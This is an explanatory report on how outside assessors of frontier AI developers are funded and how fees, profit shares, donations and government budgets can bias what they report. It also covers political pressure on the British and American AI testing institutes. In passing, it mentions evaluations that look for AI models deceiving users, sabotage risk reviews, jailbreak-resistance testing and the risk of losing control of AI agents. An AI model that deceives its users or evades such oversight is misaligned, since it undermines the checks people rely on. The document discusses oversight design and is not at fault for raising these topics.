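# Who Pays the Assessors of AI Companies: Government Funding, Profit Shares and Conflicts of Interest

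## Who assesses AI developers, who pays them, and what they decide

A third-party assessor of AI is an organisation outside an AI company that examines the company's models or safety practices and reports its findings to others. Governments, customers, investors and insurers read these reports because they cannot inspect the models themselves. The companies that build the models are called developers, and the few that build the most capable ones, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Assessing them is a young trade. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the specialised bodies doing it had only a few hundred full-time staff between them at the end of 2025.

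Demand for outside evaluators has since grown quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators a permanent place inside their companies, and developers pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described a race to decide who would do this work.

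An assessor funded by fees from the developer it examines faces different pressures from one funded by public money, donations or a share of the developer's profits. These pressures affect what the assessor writes, whom it examines, how much it sees, and whether it withdraws when something is wrong.

### What an outsider adds

A developer's own testers usually know its models better than outsiders can. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, therefore treats outside assessment as a complement to internal work, not a replacement. Outside assessors can check how the developer ran its tests and whether its conclusions follow. They can also test the same safety claims with their own methods. Some provide expertise the developer lacks, in biology for instance, though in that role they are more like extra staff than a check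 on the developer.

Internal testers cannot give a disinterested verdict, because their employer has to decide whether a model is too risky to release while competing to release it first. Brundage and colleagues say this puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. People who work closely together also tend to stop voicing doubts. An assessor that visits several developers can notice that one of them has skipped a precaution the others take. Some evidence suggests that outside testing works. The British and American government institutes found safety problems before release, and developers then fixed them. The conflict of interest inside the developer is real, though several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess developers and so have an interest in the case they make.

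Another reason to use outside assessors is that some evidence about a model's safety would help criminals or competitors if the developer published it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access for outsiders as a solution, in which the assessor reads the confidential material and publishes its reasoned conclusions. Readers cannot check the evidence themselves, so they have to trust the assessor and will want to know who pays it.

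### Evaluation, review and audit

According to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025), people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) interchangeably. At least three activities are worth distinguishing.

A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. The assessor might set the model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, or look for signs that it deceives its users. Most evaluators have no more access than an ordinary customer, so they send the model questions and read its answers.

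To review a developer's risk report, an assessor checks whether the evidence supports the developer's argument that a model is safe enough. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) did this for a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. After reading additional non-public material, METR judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, a judgment that leaves open how large the risk was.

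Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. The skills seem so different to him that he doubts whether one organisation should do both. He calls turning private facts into conclusions that outsiders can read "evidence-laundering", though he does not mean it as an insult.

An audit uses non-public information to check a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole organisation, including its security, its records of how it makes safety decisions, and the models it uses only internally, since a model can do damage before any customer uses it. They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest is the best current practice, and they count an earlier METR review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits to reach it. At the highest level, which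 nobody yet knows how to reach, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer.

Audits in this full sense did not exist when they wrote, partly because there was no standard for them. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no agreement on what a rigorous audit involves. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that developers do not make the kind of structured, standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra works at METR, so she is expressing doubt about her own field. Without a standard for what counts as a pass, more depends on the assessor's judgment, and whoever pays the assessor has more room to influence that judgment.

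### Kinds of assessor

Governments fund institutes that test AI models. As of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had much less.

METR, the best-known of the non-profits, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It relies on donations, has accepted no funding from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. However, the companies it studies let it use their models extensively for free. Its supporters include the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office, so part of its money is public.

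The most prominent commercial assessor is Accenture, a consultancy rather than an accounting firm. In September 2026 Anthropic named it the first embedded assessor of its frontier models, which means Accenture's staff will work inside Anthropic with continuing access. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays for the work directly, but it conceded in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist.

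Specialised start-ups sell narrower services. Gray Swan, for instance, tests whether users can talk a model out of its safeguards.

### Who pays

Several assessors have more than one source of income, so who pays them is a better guide to their incentives than what type of organisation they are. The table shows the typical case for each payer. An appropriation is money that a legislature grants to a public body for a set period. A profit share is any claim whose value rises with a developer's profits. It can be a percentage of profit, shares in the company, or a fee that depends on the outcome. A shared fund collects money from many payers, and a body that no single developer controls uses it to pay assessors.

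| Payer | Who chooses the assessor | Who can stop the money | What the payer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature (appropriation) | The law or a minister, by setting up a public body | The legislature, at the next budget | Public safety and national security, often a strong domestic industry too |
| Assessed developer (fee) | The developer | The developer, by not renewing the contract | A report that others believe, without delay or embarrassment |
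| Holder of a profit share | The holder, or whoever designs the scheme | The holder; a fall in profits also cuts the sum | Higher profits, and no disaster large enough to wipe them out |
| Donor | The donor picks the assessor, which picks its own subjects | The donor, when a grant ends | Progress on the donor's cause |
| Shared fund | The body that runs the fund | The contributors together, or the law behind a levy | Reports that many parties can use, at a bearable cost |
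| Insurer | The insurer, or the developer from the insurer's list | The insurer; the developer too, by buying cover elsewhere | An accurate estimate of the claims it may have to pay |

A developer that pays an assessor year by year can show its displeasure at the next renewal without giving a reason. A legislature that funds an assessor can cut the budget just as quietly, but a developer that wanted the cut would first have to persuade the legislators.

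Donations and developers' fees pay for most assessment today. An article in Tech Policy Press that proposes a funding plan calls the current arrangement unsustainable. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, funds run by regulators, industry levies and payments from large customers as alternatives, but recommend none yet because there is so little evidence of how well they work.

Their list does not include funding an assessor with a percentage of a developer's profits. That arrangement is mainly a design option that someone might have reasons to adopt, but indirect versions already exist. Many specialists in the field hold shares in frontier developers, and Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that an assessor's donors may also hold undisclosed stakes. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues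 would apply that rule to lead auditors but let other team members keep working if they disclose their shares, because a complete ban might leave too few qualified people.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

An assessor is independent in fact if it reports what it finds, free from undue influence. It is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would believe it was free from such influence. The distinction comes from financial auditing, where a firm needs both kinds of independence because investors cannot know what an auditor is thinking and must rely on what they can see.

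An assessor can be impartial and still appear to have a conflict of interest. METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Curi reported that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation had ended. The investigation may well have been sound, but an outsider would still have reason to wonder, and METR's refusal of developers' money doesn't settle that kind of doubt. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, compares METR with accountants, whose rules would generally treat having lived with or dated the people under audit as a conflict. METR itself has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and an office building that it shares with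 some of them. The usual reply is that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to judge their models. That reply addresses the assessors' competence but not the appearance of a conflict.

Commercial ties raise the same worry. In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors, asks that embedded assessors have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. On its face, the arrangement fails this condition, even if Accenture's reports turn out to be candid.

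An assessor can also look more independent than it is. It may take no fees, hold no shares and have no friends at the developer, but still need the developer's permission to see next year's model. Brundage and colleagues warn that such an assessor may soften a finding to keep its access, and nothing in its accounts would show it.

### Access decisions and exit decisions

Financial auditing is a familiar example of the choices that assessors and their clients make. A furniture maker asks an accounting firm to audit its accounts. The firm looks into the company and decides whether to accept the work. During the audit, it asks to count the stock in a warehouse, and the managers refuse. The firm can then report that it could not verify the stock, decline to give any opinion, or resign. The managers can look for a more lenient firm the next year.

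Access decisions come first. They determine which developers an assessor takes on or admits to a scheme, and what the assessor may see. Assessors have too few staff to cover every developer, so they choose based on the likely risk of a system and how much they expect to learn. Developers decide whether to give an assessor access, and how much. Documents alone may not help much. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people.

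Developers can also control what evidence assessors publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR wide access but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly where evidence is missing.

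When a developer refuses access, the assessor has to decide how to interpret the refusal. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw an adverse inference if the developer has no good reason, as accounting standards provide. Buck Shlegeris points out that if an assessor marks developers down for silence, its scores no longer show its best estimate of the risk, and insiders who know better will dismiss them. But if the assessor simply gives its best guess, developers can benefit from hiding unfavorable information.

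Exit decisions end the relationship between assessor and developer, or the resulting approval. The assessor may resign or withdraw its approval, and the developer may dismiss the assessor or let the contract run out and hire a different assessor. Assessment of AI is still voluntary in most places, so a developer that loses its assessor can often carry on without one, whereas a listed company that loses its auditor has to find another.

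The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* surveys proposals including independent verification organisations (IVOs), private assessors that a government would license to certify developers against safety goals. An IVO would make an access decision when it admitted a developer to its certification scheme and an exit decision when it expelled one. The government would make the same two decisions about the IVO when it granted or revoked the licence. An assessor that depends on certification fees loses income each time it expels a developer, which gives it a reason to delay expulsions.

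To reduce discretion, Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate name the conditions it rests on, such as the model's version and safety settings. A material change in any of them would suspend or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. Someone must still decide which changes are material, and there is no agreed threshold for AI.

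## How pay can change an assessor's report

Suppose an assessor finds a serious flaw in an AI system shortly before its release. If the assessor reports the flaw, the developer delays the release and fixes it. If the assessor hides the flaw, the system is released on time and may later cause an accident. A short calculation shows how much the assessor could gain by hiding the flaw, and how that gain depends on where its funding comes from.

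### A flaw that the assessor could hide

The assessor gains nothing by hiding the flaw if

pL ≥ s(D − hH) + qV + gB

The left side, the deterrent, is the chance that someone exposes the assessor multiplied by what the assessor would lose if exposed. The right side is the assessor's total gain from hiding the flaw, through a profit share, future fees and a public budget. The numbers below are invented and only show how the parts fit together.

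| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that someone exposes the hiding | 20% |
| L | Cost of exposure to the assessor | $20 million |
| s | Assessor's share of the developer's profit | 0.1% |
| D | Profit the developer loses if the release is late | $2 billion |
| h | Chance that the hidden flaw causes an accident | 5% |
| H | Cost of an accident to the developer | $30 billion |
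| q | Fall in the chance of rehiring after a bad report | 30 percentage points |
| V | Value of future work for the developer | $10 million |
| g | Chance that a bad report leads to a political budget cut | 10% |
| B | Budget at stake | $60 million |

The deterrent is 20% of $20 million, or $4 million. The next table compares it with what the assessor would gain by hiding the flaw under different kinds of funding. The last column gives the chance of exposure at which the assessor would no longer gain by hiding it.

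| Source of the assessor's money | Gain from hiding | Does it exceed $4 million? | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | $3 million | No | 15% |
| Share of this year's profit | $2 million | No | 10% |
| Fees and a share of this year's profit | $5 million | Yes | 25% |
| Long-dated profit share | $0.5 million | No | 2.5% |
| Fees and a long-dated profit share | $3.5 million | No | 17.5% |
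| Public budget under political pressure | $6 million | Yes | 30% |

The two kinds of profit share differ in whether the holder bears part of the cost of an accident. Someone with a share of this year's profit has probably collected the money before anything goes wrong, so hiding the flaw gains them 0.1% of the $2 billion that a delay would cost, or $2 million. Someone who must hold the share for many years also bears 0.1% of the expected accident cost, which is 5% of $30 billion, or $1.5 billion. Hiding the flaw therefore gains them only 0.1% of $500 million, or $500,000. An assessor that earns fees as well as a long-dated share is still slightly better off reporting the flaw, but it would do better to hide it if the chance of exposure fell from 20% to 17%.

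The publicly funded assessor does worst here, but only because the example gives it a large budget and a one-in-ten chance of losing that budget over an unwelcome report. If the chance were below about 7%, it would report the flaw. How often legislatures punish assessors in this way has to be found from evidence, since it can't be derived from the inequality.

### Harm to people outside the company

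The $30 billion covers only the developer's own losses from an accident, such as lost customers. Suppose the accident would also do $100 billion of damage to other people, which at a 5% chance is an expected loss of $5 billion. Releasing the flawed system on time would then bring in $2 billion in profit, against expected losses of $1.5 billion for the developer and $5 billion for everyone else, leaving society $4.5 billion worse off on average. The holder of a long-dated profit share would still gain an average of $0.5 million from the release, because the $100 billion of damage to others doesn't reduce the developer's profits.

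Patience therefore corrects only part of the problem, because it makes the assessor care about the developer's future, including disasters that would ruin the developer, but not about harm for which the developer never pays. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a milder version of this problem when AI companies supply models to other businesses. The supplier may spend too little on safety because it does not receive the full benefit. The paper covers everyday faults such as toxic language and bad advice, not catastrophes.

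If the law made the developer pay for all the damage, H would rise to $130 billion and the assessor would gain $4.5 million from the same profit share by reporting. But a company can't lose more than it is worth. With these numbers, a long-dated share favours reporting only if an accident would cost the developer more than $40 billion, so no liability rule could make the share favour reporting when the developer is worth less than that.

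### The reward for finding flaws

The discussion so far assumes that the assessor has already found a flaw, but finding one takes work. The simplest way to remove the temptation to hide flaws is to give the assessor a fixed budget that nobody will change in response to its reports, with no fees or profit share. The assessor then has nothing to gain by hiding a flaw, so the right side of the inequality is zero. But this does little to make the assessor look for flaws, because it gets the same money whether it probes a system for three months or runs a standard set of tests in an afternoon.

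Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, found this problem in a model of credit-rating agencies, the firms that grade how likely borrowers are to default. They examined a plan under which companies issuing bonds would pay the agency in advance, whatever rating it gave. This removed the incentive to inflate ratings. But if the agency could choose how carefully to investigate after being paid, and nobody could check, it would do as little as possible and its ratings would be no better than chance. Issuers would foresee this and not hire it. The paper concluded that such a plan needs someone to oversee the agencies' methods. *Credit Rating Industry*, a survey of the theory by Jeon and Lovo (2013), makes the same point about one-off deals, but adds that an agency that expects to stay in business has a reason to work, because it needs to protect its reputation.

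Concern for reputation may not do much to make assessors test thoroughly, though. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, investors punish an agency that knew an investment was bad and called it good, but they forgive an honest mistake. If readers of AI assessments react the same way, an assessor can protect itself by not running the test that would reveal a flaw, because it then has nothing to hide. Stiffer penalties for hiding flaws could therefore make shallow testing more attractive, unless someone also judges how thorough the testing was.

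An assessor may write a bad report simply to save money. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, describes a German laboratory that performed 40,000 unsound tests for mad cow disease, mainly to cut costs. When this came out in 2002, the government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle. In his theory, a certifier that takes a bribe also saves the cost of an inspection.

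Paying assessors for each flaw they find would give them a reason to look, but Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) warn in *Both eyes open* that rewarding them only for catching flaws can discourage better methods of testing. A fixed budget is less of a problem where the staff want to find flaws anyway, as many people who go into AI safety presumably do. Relying on that motivation is risky once the work becomes routine.

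### Reputation as a deterrent

The $4 million deterrent comes mostly from the risk to the assessor's reputation. If governments, customers and insurers stop believing an assessor, developers have little reason to hire it. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, a rating agency inflates a rating when the fee is larger than the expected loss from damage to its reputation. This is the same comparison as above, with fees as the only temptation.

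This deterrent is weaker when accidents are rare. The example has a 20% chance of exposure but only a 5% chance of an accident, so it assumes that the truth usually comes out in another way, perhaps through a leak or another assessor's tests. If only an accident could reveal the hidden flaw, p could be no higher than 5%. The deterrent would shrink to $1 million, and an assessor that depended on fees would gain by hiding the flaw.

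Even after an accident, someone has to trace it to the flaw and show that the assessor knew. Bolton and colleagues assume for simplicity that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, but admit that this is difficult in practice. It is likely to be even harder with AI, because a bond default is unmistakable, whereas investigators may disagree about whether a particular weakness in a model contributed to a cyberattack. If they could trace the accident and prove what the assessor knew only half the time, the deterrent would be $0.5 million, a sixth of what the assessor gains through fees. The "evidence-laundering" that Buck Shlegeris describes lowers the odds further, because readers who never see the private evidence cannot notice that someone has softened the conclusion.

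When failures are rare, a wish to look accurate can also distort reports. Jeon and Lovo describe a model in which a rating agency is unsure of its own information and wants to be proved right. If default is very unlikely to begin with, the agency ignores what it has found and predicts no default. An AI assessor with a worrying but ambiguous test result is in a similar position, because a report of "no serious problem" will probably turn out to be correct this year, whatever the test showed.

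An assessor with few clients has less to lose if it is caught hiding something. Suppose that fees are the only temptation and that exposure would cost the assessor all its other clients, each worth as much as this one. The assessor then needs q/p other clients to make hiding unprofitable. With the invented numbers that is 1.5, so two are enough. If the chance of exposure is 5%, it needs six, and there are only a handful of frontier developers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) raises the same concern about small reviewers, who may depend on one large client for much of their revenue. It also notes that companies tend to look for auditors with a strong reputation, which creates pressure in the other direction.

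An assessor's other income matters too. Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, found that concern for its reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if it earns enough from work other than rating complex products. Otherwise the agency builds up trust and starts inflating ratings once its reputation is good enough. By that reasoning, Accenture, which earns most of its money elsewhere, should be harder to corrupt than a start-up that only assesses AI, provided that a scandal in AI assessment would damage the rest of Accenture's business.

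There is reason to doubt that it would. The biggest accounting firms, including EY in Germany and KPMG in Britain, have survived severe sanctions for failed audits. An article from CUHK Business School describes research on how companies compensate for a tarnished auditor, which suggests that some keep it. If clients stay, L is small, and a famous name does little to guarantee an honest report.

New assessors have the opposite problem. Jeon and Lovo model an entrant that must build its reputation within a limited time or go out of business. This deadline makes truthful ratings impossible to sustain, and the public never learns how good the entrant's information was. Corona and Randhawa's *The Auditor's Slippery Slope* (2010) shows that an auditor may misreport even when it cares only about its reputation. For example, an assessor that approved a flawed system last year might not report the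 flaw now, because doing so would draw attention to its earlier report.

### When the seller pays the certifier

*Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (2026), a study of an online market, explains when sellers can save the cost of a certifier by grading their own products. Buyers can believe a seller's grading as long as the seller would lose more from a damaged reputation than they would gain by lying. Above a certain product value, lying becomes profitable and an outside certificate is worth its price. The release of a frontier model, with billions at stake, is probably well above that point. However, the study assumes that a bad product cannot pass the certifier's inspection, so it takes the certifier's honesty for granted.

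Strausz asks what would keep the certifier honest. His certifier charges a fee f, and each inspection costs it c. Quality varies evenly between 0 and 1, and a buyer who knew the quality would pay exactly that much. Only sellers with quality above 2f find a certificate worth buying, so honest work earns (1 − 2f)(f − c) per period on average. The seller of a worthless product would pay a bribe of up to 1 − f for a perfect certificate. That bribe is worth λ(1 − f) to the certifier, where λ is 1 for cash and lower for indirect favours, such as lucrative side contracts. If δ is the value today of a dollar earned next period, the certifier stays honest when

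λ(1 − f) ≤ δ(1 − 2f)(f − c)/(1 − δ)

The left side is the bribe, and the right side is all future income from honest work. If inspection costs nothing and bribes come in cash, the certifier must value next period's dollar at 85 cents or more to refuse them, even at the best possible fee. If the bribes are instead favours worth half of what they cost the seller, 74 cents is enough.

High fees therefore help to keep a certifier honest, because they give it more to lose. Having many clients also helps, since a certifier that takes a bribe from one risks the income from all of them. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly. He also suggests that the American law separating auditing from consulting after the Enron scandal may have made auditors less honest by reducing their future income. The same reasoning would be an argument against forbidding AI assessors to sell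 other services to the developers they assess. But such services are also a convenient way to pay a bribe, as Strausz's account of Enron and its auditor shows, and he does not establish which effect is larger.

A certifier can also mislead without lying, by saying very little. Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) shows that a monopoly certifier may earn the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard. A very precise certificate attracts only the best sellers, but mediocre sellers will also pay for a vague one, because buyers would assume the worst of anyone without it. An AI assessor that reported only that a company had passed could be honest and profitable while giving readers almost no useful information.

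In Lizzeri's theory, competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. Bolton and colleagues find that it does harm, because an issuer can ask two agencies for a rating and publish the better one. The results differ partly because Lizzeri's certifiers commit to a rule for what they will disclose, while in the ratings model the client decides after seeing the result. The remedy in the ratings model is to require payment in advance and publication of every rating, provided the agencies also do careful work. If ratings are still inflated, the market works worse than it would without agencies, because trusting investors buy things they would otherwise have avoided.

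Some economists think the seller's payment gets too much of the blame. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that certification reveals more when sellers pay for it than when buyers do, because a seller's decision to go without a certificate is informative. Cole and Cooley show in *Rating Agencies* that reputation can keep ratings sound even when issuers pay. They blame distortions on the freedom to keep a bad rating secret and on regulators' reliance on ratings. Both arguments are weaker for AI at present. When assessment is voluntary and often confidential, a missing assessment tells outsiders little, because the developer may have refused one, failed one or never considered one.

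### How well the assumptions hold

Most people with a conflict of interest probably don't calculate whether to hide a flaw they know about, unlike the assessor in the inequality. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the usual process "moral seduction", in which professionals fail to notice how far their interests have compromised them. In the experiments of Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, participants' judgments favoured the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments matched their public ones, so they seem to have believed what they said.

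Changing who pays the assessor works against both deliberate lies and sincere bias. A higher chance of exposure or a larger penalty deters an assessor that is about to lie, but does little to influence one that sincerely thinks a flaw is minor because its biggest client thinks so.

Evidence from accounting suggests that higher fees do not always make auditors more lenient. Larger clients pay more, but *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that, among companies in financial trouble, auditors were more likely to warn of possible failure when the client was large. It attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations, which suffer more when a large client collapses. In the inequality, L grows along with V. *The Relationship between Auditor Accuracy and Auditor Size* (Lennox, 1998) found that large auditors are more accurate than small ones, and considered whether this is because they have more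 future fees to lose or because they have more money for injured investors to sue for. Both reasons are weaker in AI assessment, where few clients have failed publicly and it is unclear who could sue.

Other evidence does suggest that an assessor's relationship with the client matters. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. That leniency could come from friendship as easily as from hope of further work. The paper also cites a randomised trial in which environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool rather than by the firm they audited. There is hardly any evidence for AI. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated a market in which evaluators earned revenue from the AI companies they evaluated. Average safety fell by a mean of 0.011 over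 two runs, which are too few to tell whether the payment made any difference.

For an unpaid assessor, V should include the value of future access to the developer's models, because the developer controls the terms of an evaluation whether it pays the evaluator or merely invites it (*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). That value varies a good deal. Shlegeris says that losing official relationships with developers would disappoint Redwood Research but would not threaten its existence.

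Assessors can also play down a flaw without hiding it entirely, by calling a serious flaw moderate or agreeing to a scope that leaves it out. This may be enough to keep the release on schedule, and it is safer for the assessor because it is hard to prove that a mild rating was dishonest. If softening the report halves the chance of exposure to 10%, the deterrent in the example falls to $2 million. The fee-paid assessor would then gain by playing down the flaw, even though it had nothing to gain by hiding it.

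## Assessors funded by government

An assessor funded by a government appropriation gains nothing when a developer sells more, so its budget is the only temptation from the earlier inequality that remains. Ministers and legislators grant that budget, usually for one year at a time, and they have their own reasons to welcome some findings and fear others.

### How the money arrives

In the United States, Congress funds whole departments, and the AI assessor sits several levels below them. *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) is the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends a total of $81.06 billion. The Commerce Department passes part of its share to the National Institute of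 Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's AI testing body, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one dollar in every 8,000 of the bill's total, so it could shrink without any legislator having to vote against AI testing.

Officials can also redirect money after Congress has granted it, and the committees try to limit this. In its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, which covers a separate bill, the Senate committee asks each agency for a spending plan within 45 days of the bill becoming law. An agency that wants to move money between programmes has to justify the change in detail. But these rules apply to items for which Congress or its committees have named a dollar amount. An assessor with no named amount depends on how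 its parent body divides a larger sum.

Yearly budgets are often late, too. The committee was still working on its Commerce draft on 12 November 2026, six weeks into the year the bill was meant to fund. In such gaps, American agencies usually get temporary funding at about the previous year's level, which makes it hard to plan or hire. Congress can grant money for more than one year. The same draft lets the Commerce Department's trade agency keep $102 million of its $590 million until September 2028. An assessor with multi-year funding would depend less on the next budget vote.

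Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funds the AI Security Institute (AISI) from a budget that the Treasury sets and Parliament approves. The government normally has a majority in the House of Commons, so ministers usually get the budget they ask for. AISI's funding is therefore fairly safe while ministers support the institute, but they could easily remove it if they changed their minds.

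### The British and American institutes

| | AISI (Britain) | CAISSI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| First name | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
| Parent body | Science department | NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Funding | £66 million a year in late 2025; £120 million more announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff in late 2025 | Far fewer; the Associated Press calls the centre "tiny" |
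| Power to compel tests | None; developers cooperate voluntarily | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |
| Leadership in November 2026 | Two directors | An acting director, who also runs NIST |
| Test results | Publishes research | Stopped publishing in 2026 |

The £120 million figure comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It is a single sum, not a yearly rate, but at about $160 million it equals sixteen years of CAISI's current funding. The United States has most of the frontier developers but spends much less than Britain on testing their models.

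Both bodies originally had "safety" in their names. In February 2025 the British government changed the word to "security" and told the institute to focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons. NIST (2025) described the renamed American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. CAISI therefore both tests companies and helps them, and a harsh report could make them less willing to seek its help. It took a third name in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

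The new name shows how freely the executive can redefine a body that isn't established by law, though it doesn't show that the testing changed. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) covered a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the American centre into law and authorise its funding. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, so the bill would do more to protect the centre's existence than its budget.

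### Pressure on CAISSI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the centre. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department replaced Burns with Chris Fall while Burns was still settling in. The department thanked Burns and said only that it had changed course. The Democratic representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Burns had lasted four days, and that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards his former employer. Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the centre has had no permanent leader since.

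CAISI also stopped publishing findings. In June the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing those on frontier models. In August Khanna asked why it no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. A wish to protect American developers would not explain withholding findings about their Chinese rivals, so there may be more than one reason. Customers and insurers get no warning from findings that stay inside the government.

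In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre.

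Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to a story published on 8 November (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics feared that the executive would politicise the centre's decisions and might change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

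The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about CAISSI. In a statement, it cited Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a risk report he had commissioned from his council of science advisers, and promised "continued U.S. leadership on SI".

An informal reporting line is hard for outsiders to check because it may leave no record of who asked for what. That alone makes the centre look less independent, though none of this proves that anyone has altered a finding.

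In the inequality, the political threat is a budget cut, but the events at CAISSI suggest there are easier ways to put pressure on an assessor than persuading legislators to cut its budget. Officials can replace the director, stop publication or change whom the staff answer to, all without a vote in Congress. A developer that wanted a quieter assessor might need to win over only a few people. The value B in the inequality should therefore include the director's job and the freedom to publish, as well as the money.

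But developers sometimes want a strong assessor. The Associated Press also reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A respected government test may help a company reassure its customers.

AISI has had an easier year. On 29 November 2026 its directors warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to control them, though they stressed how uncertain this was (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and published it. He also credited Rishi Sunak, a former prime minister from the rival party, with founding the institute (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). An institute that both main parties are proud of is less likely to lose its budget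 after an election.

The letter is only a mild test of AISI's independence, because the warning suited Burnham. He had said in September that AI would top the agenda for Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and he was about to propose principles for controlling it. A report that embarrassed ministers, or a company they were courting, would be a harder test. Burnham also chose when the public would see the letter. In both countries politicians control when the public sees the results of publicly funded work, and in 2026 British politicians were more willing to release them.

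### Governments that promote and buy AI

The budget package that gave AISI its £120 million was mostly meant to make Britain richer and safer with AI. HM Treasury added £60 million to a fund that invests in British AI companies, which gives the state a financial interest in their success. It also announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab is separate from AISI, but the government that funds AISI will be accepting free services from two of the companies it assesses, possibly worth more than AISI's own increase. A minister who receives a bad report about one of their models will also have to consider how responding to it could affect the lab.

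The government is also a customer, because it wants AI to speed up public services. That gives it good reason to want faults found before it buys, but a department that has already announced a purchase may be less interested in finding them.

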